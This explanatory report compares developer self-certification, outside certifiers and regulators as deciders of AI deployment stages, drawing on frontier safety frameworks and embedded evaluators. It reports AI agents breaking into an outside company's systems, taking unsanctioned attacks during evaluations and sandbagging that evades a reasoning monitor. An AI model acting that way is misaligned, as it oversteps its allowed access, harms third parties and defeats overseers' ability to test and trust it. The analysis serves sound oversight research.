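# Who decides when an AI system moves to wider or less supervised deployment: developers, outside certifiers or regulators

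## Deployment stages and the three ways to decide on moving between them

Staged deployment means releasing an artificial intelligence (AI) system in steps. The company that built the system uses it first, followed by a few outside organisations and then the public, and at some point people stop approving each action the system takes. Every step lets more people use the system and exposes more people to any faults the tests missed. The developer, an independent certifier or a government regulator can decide when to take the next step, and there is no settled view on which of them should. Drugs, aircraft and medical devices also need approval to reach the market, and who gives it varies by industry and country.

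### What makes up a stage

A deployment stage is a level of release, defined by who may use a system, what it may do and how closely people supervise it. Advancement is a move to a wider or less supervised stage.

Research on release has often mapped one of these dimensions at a time. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud-based, downloadable and fully open. For supervision, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents (AI systems that act, for instance by running code or browsing the web) into five levels by the role they leave to the user. At the lowest level the user is an operator, who does the planning and calls on the agent for help. At the next three levels the user is a collaborator, then a consultant, then an approver, whom the agent contacts only when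 it is stuck or needs consent for something consequential. At the highest level the user is an observer, who can read activity logs and switch the agent off in an emergency but has no other control.

The dimensions can vary separately. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs unsupervised in the background but can do very little because its only tool is a calculator. Internal deployment, or use only within the organisation that built the system, tends to combine few users with broad powers for the system. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that companies often run internal versions with fewer safeguards than any customer gets and more permissions, such as write access to experimental code and the ability to launch training runs.

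An invented agent, Mender, shows how the dimensions combine. Mender finds and repairs faults in software.

| Stage | Who has access | What Mender may do | How people supervise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's own engineers | Change any of the company's code, start test runs | An engineer approves each change |
| Trusted partners | Ten client companies | Change code in one project per client | The client's engineer approves each change |
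| Public release | Any paying customer | The same, with filters against misuse | The customer approves each change |
| Unattended operation | Any paying customer | The same | Mender makes changes alone; the customer reads the log later |

When Mender moves from the developer's offices to the partners, it gains users but loses permissions, so the step widens deployment in one respect and narrows it in another. In the last step, the model and the customers stay the same and only the approvals disappear. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) describes a similar case, a data-operations agent that can run whole workflows by itself but works under human supervision because some of its repairs are risky without it. The organisation can loosen or tighten that supervision without re-assessing the agent's capabilities. A capability test therefore cannot settle whether Mender should take the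 last step. That decision depends on how soon customers notice a bad change and how easily they can undo it.

Deployment stages can last a long time. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, according to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). Starting internal use also requires a decision, though outsiders rarely see it made.

### The parts of a gate

A gate is the decision point between two stages. A full description of a gate includes what evidence it requires, who produces that evidence, who decides, what happens if no decision is made, and who can return the system to an earlier stage.

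Several recent designs for agents inside companies specify the evidence an agent needs before it moves up a level. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI systems, recommends at least three work cycles before an agent leaves the lowest of four tiers, five before it leaves the next and eight before it reaches the top, with no critical errors and an error rate below a set threshold. Cycle counts can miss rare faults, because eight clean cycles are weak evidence against a fault that appears once in a thousand. In *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, the kind of evidence changes with the level. An agent that only suggests code needs none, while one that merges and deploys software unattended needs, among other things, a signed record of origin for everything it produces and a log that auditors can replay.

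Producing evidence is a separate job from judging it. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes testing from attestation, the formal statement that a product meets its requirements. The maker's laboratory, the buyer's or an independent one can run the test, and a different party can make the attestation. AI agents raise a further concern because they may produce the evidence used to judge them. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) therefore calls for evidence from sources such as protected logs and hidden tests, so that the agent cannot validate its own evidence by itself. These sources need not all be outside the company.

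*The Digital Apprentice* (2026) bars the agent from increasing its own autonomy. Each increase requires evidence that the agent is competent at the particular skill and a recorded human authorisation. This stops Mender from judging its own readiness, but leaves open the harder question of whether Mender's maker should judge it.

Deployment rules also need to cover what happens when the decider does not respond. The US drug law of 1938 gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) 60 days to deny an application, a limit that *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing AI models, describes as one of the law's shortcomings. With the same evidence and the same overworked reviewer, a product can get through under this kind of rule but be kept out under a law that requires explicit approval.

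Moving a system back to a more supervised or limited stage usually has fewer requirements than moving it forward. In *HAIF* any team member can trigger a demotion without formal approval, and in *The Digital Apprentice* the software rolls a skill back automatically when quality falls. Mender's developer could also move Mender back as long as it runs on the developer's own servers, where the developer can monitor use and revoke access. If the developer had published the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone could keep a copy and the developer could not undo the release.

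### Who holds the decision

Three arrangements differ in who has the power to say no.

Under self-certification, the developer judges whether its own system meets the conditions for advancement. The equivalent in product safety is the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer attests that its own product conforms. According to Carnahan and Phelps, this generally suits cases where a failure would do little harm, where penalties are adequate, or where there is an effective way to remove bad products from the market. It is still self-certification if the manufacturer relies on an outside laboratory's tests, because the manufacturer signs the declaration.

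Under third-party sign-off, a system advances only if an independent body other than a government regulator agrees. Feng and colleagues outline a version for agents. The developer would submit a working agent with a written case that it behaves at a given autonomy level and no higher. The outside body would then run private tests and, if satisfied, issue a certificate naming the highest level at which the agent may operate. A new tool or working environment could invalidate the certificate. They would also let government agencies issue certificates, and if an agency's permission were compulsory, the scheme would become regulator gating. Voluntary certificates give the certifier less power, because if Mender's developer can release it without one, the certifier does not decide whether it is released. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from NTIA, the US agency that advises the president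 on telecommunications, treats voluntary certification as a help to buyers and mandatory certification before release as a form of licensing.

Under regulator gating, an AI system can advance to the next stage only with a government body's permission. *Certified Safe* describes the strict version, in which a firm may not sell a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator has approved it based on experiments. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes that regulating bodies run the tiers of AI access that developers now run themselves.

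Much of what exists falls between these. In evaluation without veto, an outside body tests the system and reports its findings but cannot stop the release. Such tests can still lead to changes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites work by the UK AI Security Institute and by CAISI, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, that found safety problems which developers then addressed before release. It also warns that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) explores a variant in which the reviewer checks whether a company is following its own safety framework, the published policy that links dangerous capabilities to tests, safeguards and release decisions. The company that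 wrote the framework still decides whether to release the system.

In delegated certification, the regulator keeps the legal decision but lets the company's own staff do some or all of the approval work. US law allows the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to delegate testing, inspection and even the issuing of certificates to qualified private parties, as FAA's *Delegated Organizations* explains. These parties include aircraft manufacturers, which are responsible for overseeing the employees who do the work, according to the US Transportation Department's inspector general (OIG, 2015). The person who finds that a part complies may therefore work for the company that wants to sell it.

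### Two ways to get it wrong

A false approval lets an unsafe system through, and a false hold keeps back a safe one. These names are clearer than numbers, because writers on drug regulation number the two errors in opposite ways. Approving a harmful drug is a "type 1" error in *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, a web page by critics of the agency, but a "Type II" error in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* (Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2014).

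The public notices false approvals more easily because they leave victims whom a reporter can find. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* describes how, when an approved drug kills a child, there are parents to interview and officials to blame, but when a child dies because a drug is still under review, the parents may never learn that the drug existed. *The Australian experiment* applies the same distinction to surgical procedures. Viscusi and Zeckhauser add that people treat harm from an action as worse than equal harm from inaction, and argue that the FDA's wish to avoid blame compounds this bias. If permission for Mender takes a year, some hospital's booking system will crash from a fault that Mender would have repaired, and nobody will trace the crash to the delay.

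The critics also argue that false approvals correct themselves, because bad outcomes lead to complaints, lawsuits and withdrawal. For AI, whether this happens depends on the deployment stage. Developers cannot recall published weights. Kwon and Casper observe that deployment inside a company produces none of the user reports or press coverage that follow a public release. A false approval of internal deployment may therefore be as hard to detect as a false hold.

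Developers are in a different position from regulators. They lose sales immediately if they wrongly hold a system back, while other people bear much of the harm if they wrongly approve one.

### Capture, delay and information asymmetry

A judging body is captured when it comes to serve the firms it judges, or those in political power, instead of the public. The usual academic definition is narrower. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, require that regulation consistently or repeatedly turn away from the public interest toward the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". A regulator that is merely wrong or slow does not meet that definition. The wider definition is useful for AI because a government may have its own reasons to favour or punish a developer. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial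 Intelligence* (2025) argues that capture by industry is far from the only problem with a central AI regulator. Capture is hard to prove under either definition. Carpenter told ProMarket that it has no agreed warning signs, and suggested reading the public interest from the statutes that a regulator is supposed to carry out.

Under self-certification, managers can press their own safety team to sign off early, even though there is no separate body to capture. A certifier may go easy on developers because their fees keep it in business. NIST training slides note that third parties are independent of the sale but have a financial interest in the assessment. A regulator may rely on the industry for expertise until it sees the risks as the industry does, or it may give in to the politicians who control its budget.

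Delay is the time a system waits at a gate beyond what it takes to gather and weigh the evidence. For a safe system, delay is a temporary false hold. Even a developer that certifies itself can cause delay by keeping its best model in-house for a lead over competitors. Third-party sign-off could cause queues if there are few competent certifiers and every update needs a renewed certificate. A regulator may be short of staff, or its officials may ask for extra tests because they don't get into trouble for doing so. Delay can also do harm after release. One comment to NTIA warned that licensing might slow the correction of errors in products already on the market.

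Information asymmetry means that the developer knows more about the system's risks than the body that judges it. Self-certification lets the best-informed party decide, but customers and the public can't check the decision. A third party sees only what its contract with the developer allows. A regulator may have the power to demand documents but not know which ones to ask for. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem with internal systems, where oversight needs information that only oversight could compel. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists information asymmetry, fast innovation and concentrated resources among the conditions that make capture more likely.

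### What an answer has to compare

Standards bodies have faced a milder version of this choice for decades. In *Conformity Assessment Considerations for Federal Agencies*, Carnahan and Phelps (2018) advise US agencies to weigh the risk and consequences of a non-conforming product against the cost of demonstrating conformity, and then to consider how much independence is needed, whether penalties and liability deter bad conduct, and how well recalls work. They acknowledge that the result is only an estimate.

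For AI, the arrangements have to be compared at the same gate. The comparison should cover how often each would produce a false approval or a false hold, how much harm those errors would do and to whom, and how long a system would wait. It should also cover what the decider could find out without relying on the developer's word, and who pays or appoints the decider. Each arrangement has to be judged as it works in practice, with the staff, fees and political pressures it would really have, because an idealized regulator or developer easily looks better than a real alternative. One decider need not suit every gate, since some steps are easier to reverse than others. The developer could reverse Mender's release to ten known partners in an afternoon, but nobody could reverse the publication of its weights.

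## AI developers that decide for themselves

Leading AI developers certify their own models under safety frameworks they publish. Anthropic adopted the first in September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counts twelve developers with such a policy. Each company writes, applies and can rewrite its own rules, so how much a framework restrains a release depends on what the company does when following a rule would cost it a lot of money.

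### From a test result to a release decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A High model makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and a Critical model creates a new route. Severe harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In cybersecurity, a model is High if, for example, it can run whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets by itself. It is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks with no human help.

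OpenAI's process starts with automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses requests, because refusals would hide what it can do. Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own leaders. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold, and can ask for more evidence, such as laboratory studies or tests by outside experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report that lists each way harm could occur, the protection against it, the evidence that the protection works and the risk that remains. The group then recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further or strengthening them.

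Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. The chief executive also appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group. The group cannot block a decision by delaying, and the chief executive can decide without it. The board of directors can reverse the final decision.

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. One covers AI systems that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and another covers systems that could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to make new ones. The third covers systems with enough access and autonomy to carry out serious sabotage. The fourth covers systems that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, especially in AI. For each threshold, Anthropic lists its own plans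 and, separately, a stricter standard that it recommends to the whole industry but does not promise to meet alone.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, its main safety document, every three to six months rather than with each release. It publishes a shorter analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. Staff experts draft the Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment goes ahead. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect some of its directors. The board and the Trust must approve the report only if a "marginal risk" argument plays a major part in the decision, meaning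 an argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that rivals' models already create.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also starts from capability levels at which a model could do severe harm without extra protection. The April version raised the security standard for models that people could misuse and added a section on governance. According to a review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, that section is thin and the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to anyone outside the company.

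### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic released a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected partners, in a programme called Project Glasswing, because of concerns about the model's skill at cyber attacks. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, was alarmed by this skill.

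None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy concerns cyber attacks, and the policy's change log since February 2026 shows no removal of such a threshold. It seems, then, that the policy did not require Anthropic to withhold a model because of its hacking skills. The company used its discretion, having clarified on its policy page on 2 April that it could pause development even where the policy did not require it (Anthropic, 2026).

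In this case, the developers used their discretion to be cautious. Anthropic gave up sales to the general public even though none of its own rules required it to. OpenAI made a similar choice at about the same time. It gave GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security work, a limited rollout aimed at vetted experts, Computing reported.

In June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with stronger safeguards, but the US government later suspended the release. Because Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, it also set no minimum safeguards for releasing a model with dangerous hacking skills to the public. Outsiders therefore had no published standard to check Anthropic's judgement against.

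### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the Critical cyber threshold in OpenAI's framework. At that level, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release the model. The 2025 text lists security controls only for High models, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical.

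On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. Some training had already stopped because OpenAI's agents had broken into an outside company's systems during a test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for the latest models the company meant to deploy. The largest planned run was still on hold, while smaller ones continued.

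According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August and confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. By then it had strong evidence for the rating. In expert-led tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer when the browser opened a file. It had also found a way to get from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI released the model two days after confirming the rating.

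Whether this followed the framework depends on how one reads the framework. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, isolated the model more strictly, encrypted saved copies and monitored all use of the model with tools. But it did not halt all of Astra's development, and the two-week pause began because of the break-in, before the company suspected a Critical rating. The framework update was also late. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewriting was under way, and neither *Path to Astra* nor the release-day summary, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), mentions a finished revision. OpenAI could answer that its new controls were the standard the framework required. The framework lets OpenAI decide what counts as such a standard, so an outsider would find it hard to prove a breach.

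The release rested on a judgement that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but the framework doesn't quantify that phrase. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, had already objected that the sections on safeguards say little about how sure OpenAI must be, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI did publish some figures for Astra, which refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, prompts that try to trick the model into helping with attacks. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. To back up the refusals, OpenAI added automatic filters and a monitor that can stop unauthorised actions. It also limited the most advanced security functions to a small group of testers at first.

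OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) discloses a weakness in the company's ability to test the model. In one experiment, researchers told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of these deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model underperformed on purpose. Astra did so only when instructed, but the finding matters because OpenAI relied partly on low test scores to rate Astra below Critical in biology and below High in AI self-improvement. An outside tester with the same tools would have the same difficulty.

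AISI's later work supports part of OpenAI's assessment but casts some doubt on its claim, made before release, that Astra was its most aligned model to date, meaning the one that best keeps to what people intend and allow. In one test built around tempting shortcuts, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack surrounding systems in 56% of runs and Astra never did. On 28 September, AISI reported that in its own simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which target software that other people depend on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Both results can be true because the simulations differed. OpenAI had already revised the system card on 9 September to stress that a test without failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

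AISI then published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) on 1 December. It had built a simulated company network, Zero Energy, with no deliberate way in, and had experts review the security design. Both models broke in (Kovacs, 2026, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*). The newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12 of its runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). In its blog post on the test, AISI notes that the network had no active defenders and that a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, but still concludes that the result supports the Critical rating. However, AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the test is evidence of how dangerous Astra would be without them, while OpenAI's decision to release depended on how well they work.

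### Use inside the company

OpenAI used Astra internally before releasing it to the public, and needed no outside body's approval to do so. Under OpenAI's own process, as described in the system card, new Astra models had to pass an alignment test before internal use, and then went through a period of restricted use before becoming widely available to staff as coding agents. Anthropic's policy deals with internal models mainly through disclosure. If Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days, by which time the model may have been in use for weeks.

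In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was running internally on a cyber test compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later tested its safeguards and believes that those on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. This fits Kwon and Casper's observation that internal versions often have fewer safeguards than the versions customers get. OpenAI had been monitoring the internal work it thought riskiest, but not every training run or other use of a model with tools.

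After the incident, OpenAI extended the monitoring to all training and evaluation with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff have another 30 minutes to confirm the alarm is false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it covers, and a competitor that skips it can use that computing power for research.

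Outside testers have had trouble with containment too. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 19 unsanctioned actions during a cyber evaluation at AISI, including attacks on real people and organisations. AISI knew of no real-world harm. The European Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain their models. These incidents suggest that internal use may not involve only a few known users, since an agent that escapes a test can affect people who never agreed to take part.

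### How firm the rules are

Anthropic's original policy contained the strongest promise in any of the three frameworks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. The commitment applied regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic removed it on 24 February 2026.

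Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the rewrite. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests did not prove that the risk was high. Second, governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Third, some of the protections for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve. RAND, a US research institute, had described the highest of its security standards for AI models as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the future safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

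In the new policy, Anthropic adds the argument that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that stopped loses its ability to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research. The first is when it has a clear lead, though the promise lapses if it stops believing the lead is significant. The second is when all competitors with such models have strong protections and Anthropic needs time to match them. In other situations, it would "strongly consider" pausing.

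Critics can reply that these are the situations in which a developer gives up least by pausing. The old commitment would have mattered most in a close race with careless rivals, where the new policy leaves Anthropic free not to pause. Any developer that believes itself more careful than the rest can also make the argument about competition, and most probably do believe this. Anthropic's reasons are still serious, because a pause by one company might have done little for safety, and openly dropping a rule is better than quietly ignoring it. But Anthropic dropped the commitment before ever having to pause under it, so nobody knows whether the company would have kept it.

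Anthropic had made smaller changes to its policy before that. In October 2024 it extended the interval between rounds of tests from three months to six. It also listed four ways it had fallen short of the letter of the policy: it had finished one round of tests three days late, replaced some of the specified tasks, left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and run tests in one area that could not establish the required safety margin. It judged the added risk minimal in every case. In May 2025, the same month it first applied one of its security standards to a model, it narrowed that standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The timing looks bad, though the company said the model's dangers did not warrant that protection, and it may be right.

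The public knows about the 2024 lapses because Anthropic chose to report them. The current policy adds a roughly annual review by a third party, who checks whether the company followed its own procedures but not whether its decisions were sound.

### What California enforces

California has made some of these promises enforceable. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish and follow a framework that explains how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, tests its models, chooses safeguards and reviews them when deciding to release a model or use it extensively in-house. If a developer breaks its framework, the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million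 per violation, which is small for companies of this size. The act also protects employees who report serious dangers and requires companies to send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from using models in-house.

Under a law like SB 53, a missed test can be a violation even if the company would prefer not to disclose it. The developer still picks the thresholds, interprets the results and decides when to release, without needing an official's approval. It can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pause commitment.

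The attorney general may also be unable to enforce promises that a company makes only in its voluntary framework. Anthropic covers its legal duties in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, and OpenAI covers its own in the *Frontier Governance Framework*. When OpenAI (2026) released that document in May, it explained that its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. The act also makes a loss of control over a model reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a break-in by an agent at another company's computers might not have to be reported on that ground.

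### The case for letting developers decide

Developers know their models best. For example, OpenAI's staff suspected a Critical rating for Astra within days of running the tests and told the public the next morning. When they worried that the model had been exposed to the answers to a public test, they built a new one from 20 recently disclosed flaws. AISI, by contrast, had limited time with Astra before release and could not finish testing how well monitors would work on the model as an agent.

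A developer can also act and revise its rules quickly. OpenAI changed its security controls within weeks of the break-in. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial of whether its models help people with dangerous biology, and found that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. A regulator that required such trials would either cause long delays or approve each model using results from an older one. Anthropic also gave up having its board approve tests in advance, because its most accurate tests changed too often.

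But the people with this knowledge also gain from the release. OpenAI's chief executive appoints the advisers, makes the decision and has the final say on changes to the framework, subject to the board. A careless competitor can also lead a more careful company to lower its own standards. OpenAI allows itself to reduce its safeguards in an area if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection, though it must announce the change, judge that overall risk does not rise meaningfully and stay more protective than the rival.

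Anthropic writes in its policy that the best way to put its industry-wide recommendations into practice is probably for third parties to govern all the leading developers and determine whose safety arguments are adequate, rather than for developers to certify themselves.

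## Outside evaluators and auditors of AI companies

Third parties test the leading AI developers' models and review their safety reports. Since the summer of 2026, some have also worked inside Anthropic or OpenAI for weeks at a time. None of the published terms gives an outside evaluator a veto over a release, so an evaluator's influence depends on what the company lets it see and publish.

### Beyond tests of finished models

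Until recently, outside evaluators often got access to a model only shortly before its release. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early model versions since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged outside assessments of areas including autonomy, deception, hacking and planning laboratory work, to supplement the tests under its own framework.

Such tests can be rushed. When OpenAI launched its o3 and o4-mini models in 2025, METR said it had been given little time to test them, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR expected that the models would have scored higher with more testing effort. A short test therefore tends to understate what a model can do, which makes a mistaken approval more likely.

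More time would not solve everything. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models work against their developers, lists three problems with testing only a model's final version. A model can do serious harm inside the company long before its release. The risk also depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. And a model may notice that it is being tested. The break-in at Hugging Face began much earlier in development, so no test of a final version could have caught it.

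For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were running internally. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. They had to approve what METR disclosed, but METR stated that, apart from exceptions marked in the report, they had held back nothing important to its conclusions.

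### METR inside Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic announced a closer arrangement with METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). According to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. They can watch how Anthropic trains its models and how the safeguards work in practice. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and the details of its models' architecture. It withholds the architecture details because METR also works with other developers, and Anthropic thinks a leak would do a lot of damage while the details seldom matter for judging risk.

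Anthropic cannot block what METR's team publishes, but it can make METR remove information in agreed categories, such as confidential intellectual property, and it has the final say on what belongs in them. METR may say publicly what access it had and whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic's other evaluators get less information, and those in its lowest tier need its approval to publish.

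Anthropic compares the team to the examiners that bank regulators station inside the largest banks. The team has similar access but not the same authority, because a bank cannot remove its examiners. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, published the month before the agreement, Gyges (2026) objected that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. The October terms answer part of this critique, since Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's publications, but METR's access is still voluntary on Anthropic's part.

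METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports give some idea of what a competent outsider adds. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's case that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. The evidence included a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

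If METR had held a veto in February and had only Anthropic's evidence to go on, it would probably have had to block a model that later evidence suggests was safe in this respect. A certifier that insists on good arguments will sometimes block safe systems because their developers argued for them badly. But the prospect of a refusal might also have led Anthropic to run a better survey.

METR's review of 20 October assessed the risk that Anthropic's models would act against people's intentions. 春夏冬 reports that METR agreed the risk of catastrophe had been low in mid-July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough rather than because of safeguards or training. METR did not trust Anthropic's methods to reveal a high risk if there had been one. Examples in the private version of the report led METR to think the monitoring was weaker than the public version implied, and it asked Anthropic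 to publish four of the withheld points. Older terms gave Anthropic the right to veto the review or cut any part of it, but it did neither.

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. METR now knows much more about Anthropic than it used to, but the public cannot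 check the redacted evidence.

The private evidence also affected whether a threshold had been crossed. In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, with a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Third-party sign-off would have given METR's reading of the threshold formal weight, whereas at present it is an unusually well-informed opinion.

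### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced agreements with four organisations. OpenAI can redact confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication.

| Evaluator and company | Access and scope | Publication |
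|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with roughly the access of Anthropic's risk team | No veto; Anthropic can remove information in agreed categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment of its monitors to follow | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
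| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; a handful of models and selected alignment tests | No results on models that only OpenAI uses; OpenAI can request redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |

METR's assessment is narrow, but METR can set its own priorities within it. METR's October 2026 review had already found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, and OpenAI then extended the monitoring. An evaluator without a veto can evidently change what a company does, at least when the company is willing.

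Apollo's agreement with OpenAI bars it from publishing what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to an explanation from Apollo quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee not on a pre-approved list, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots, and that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to talk to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

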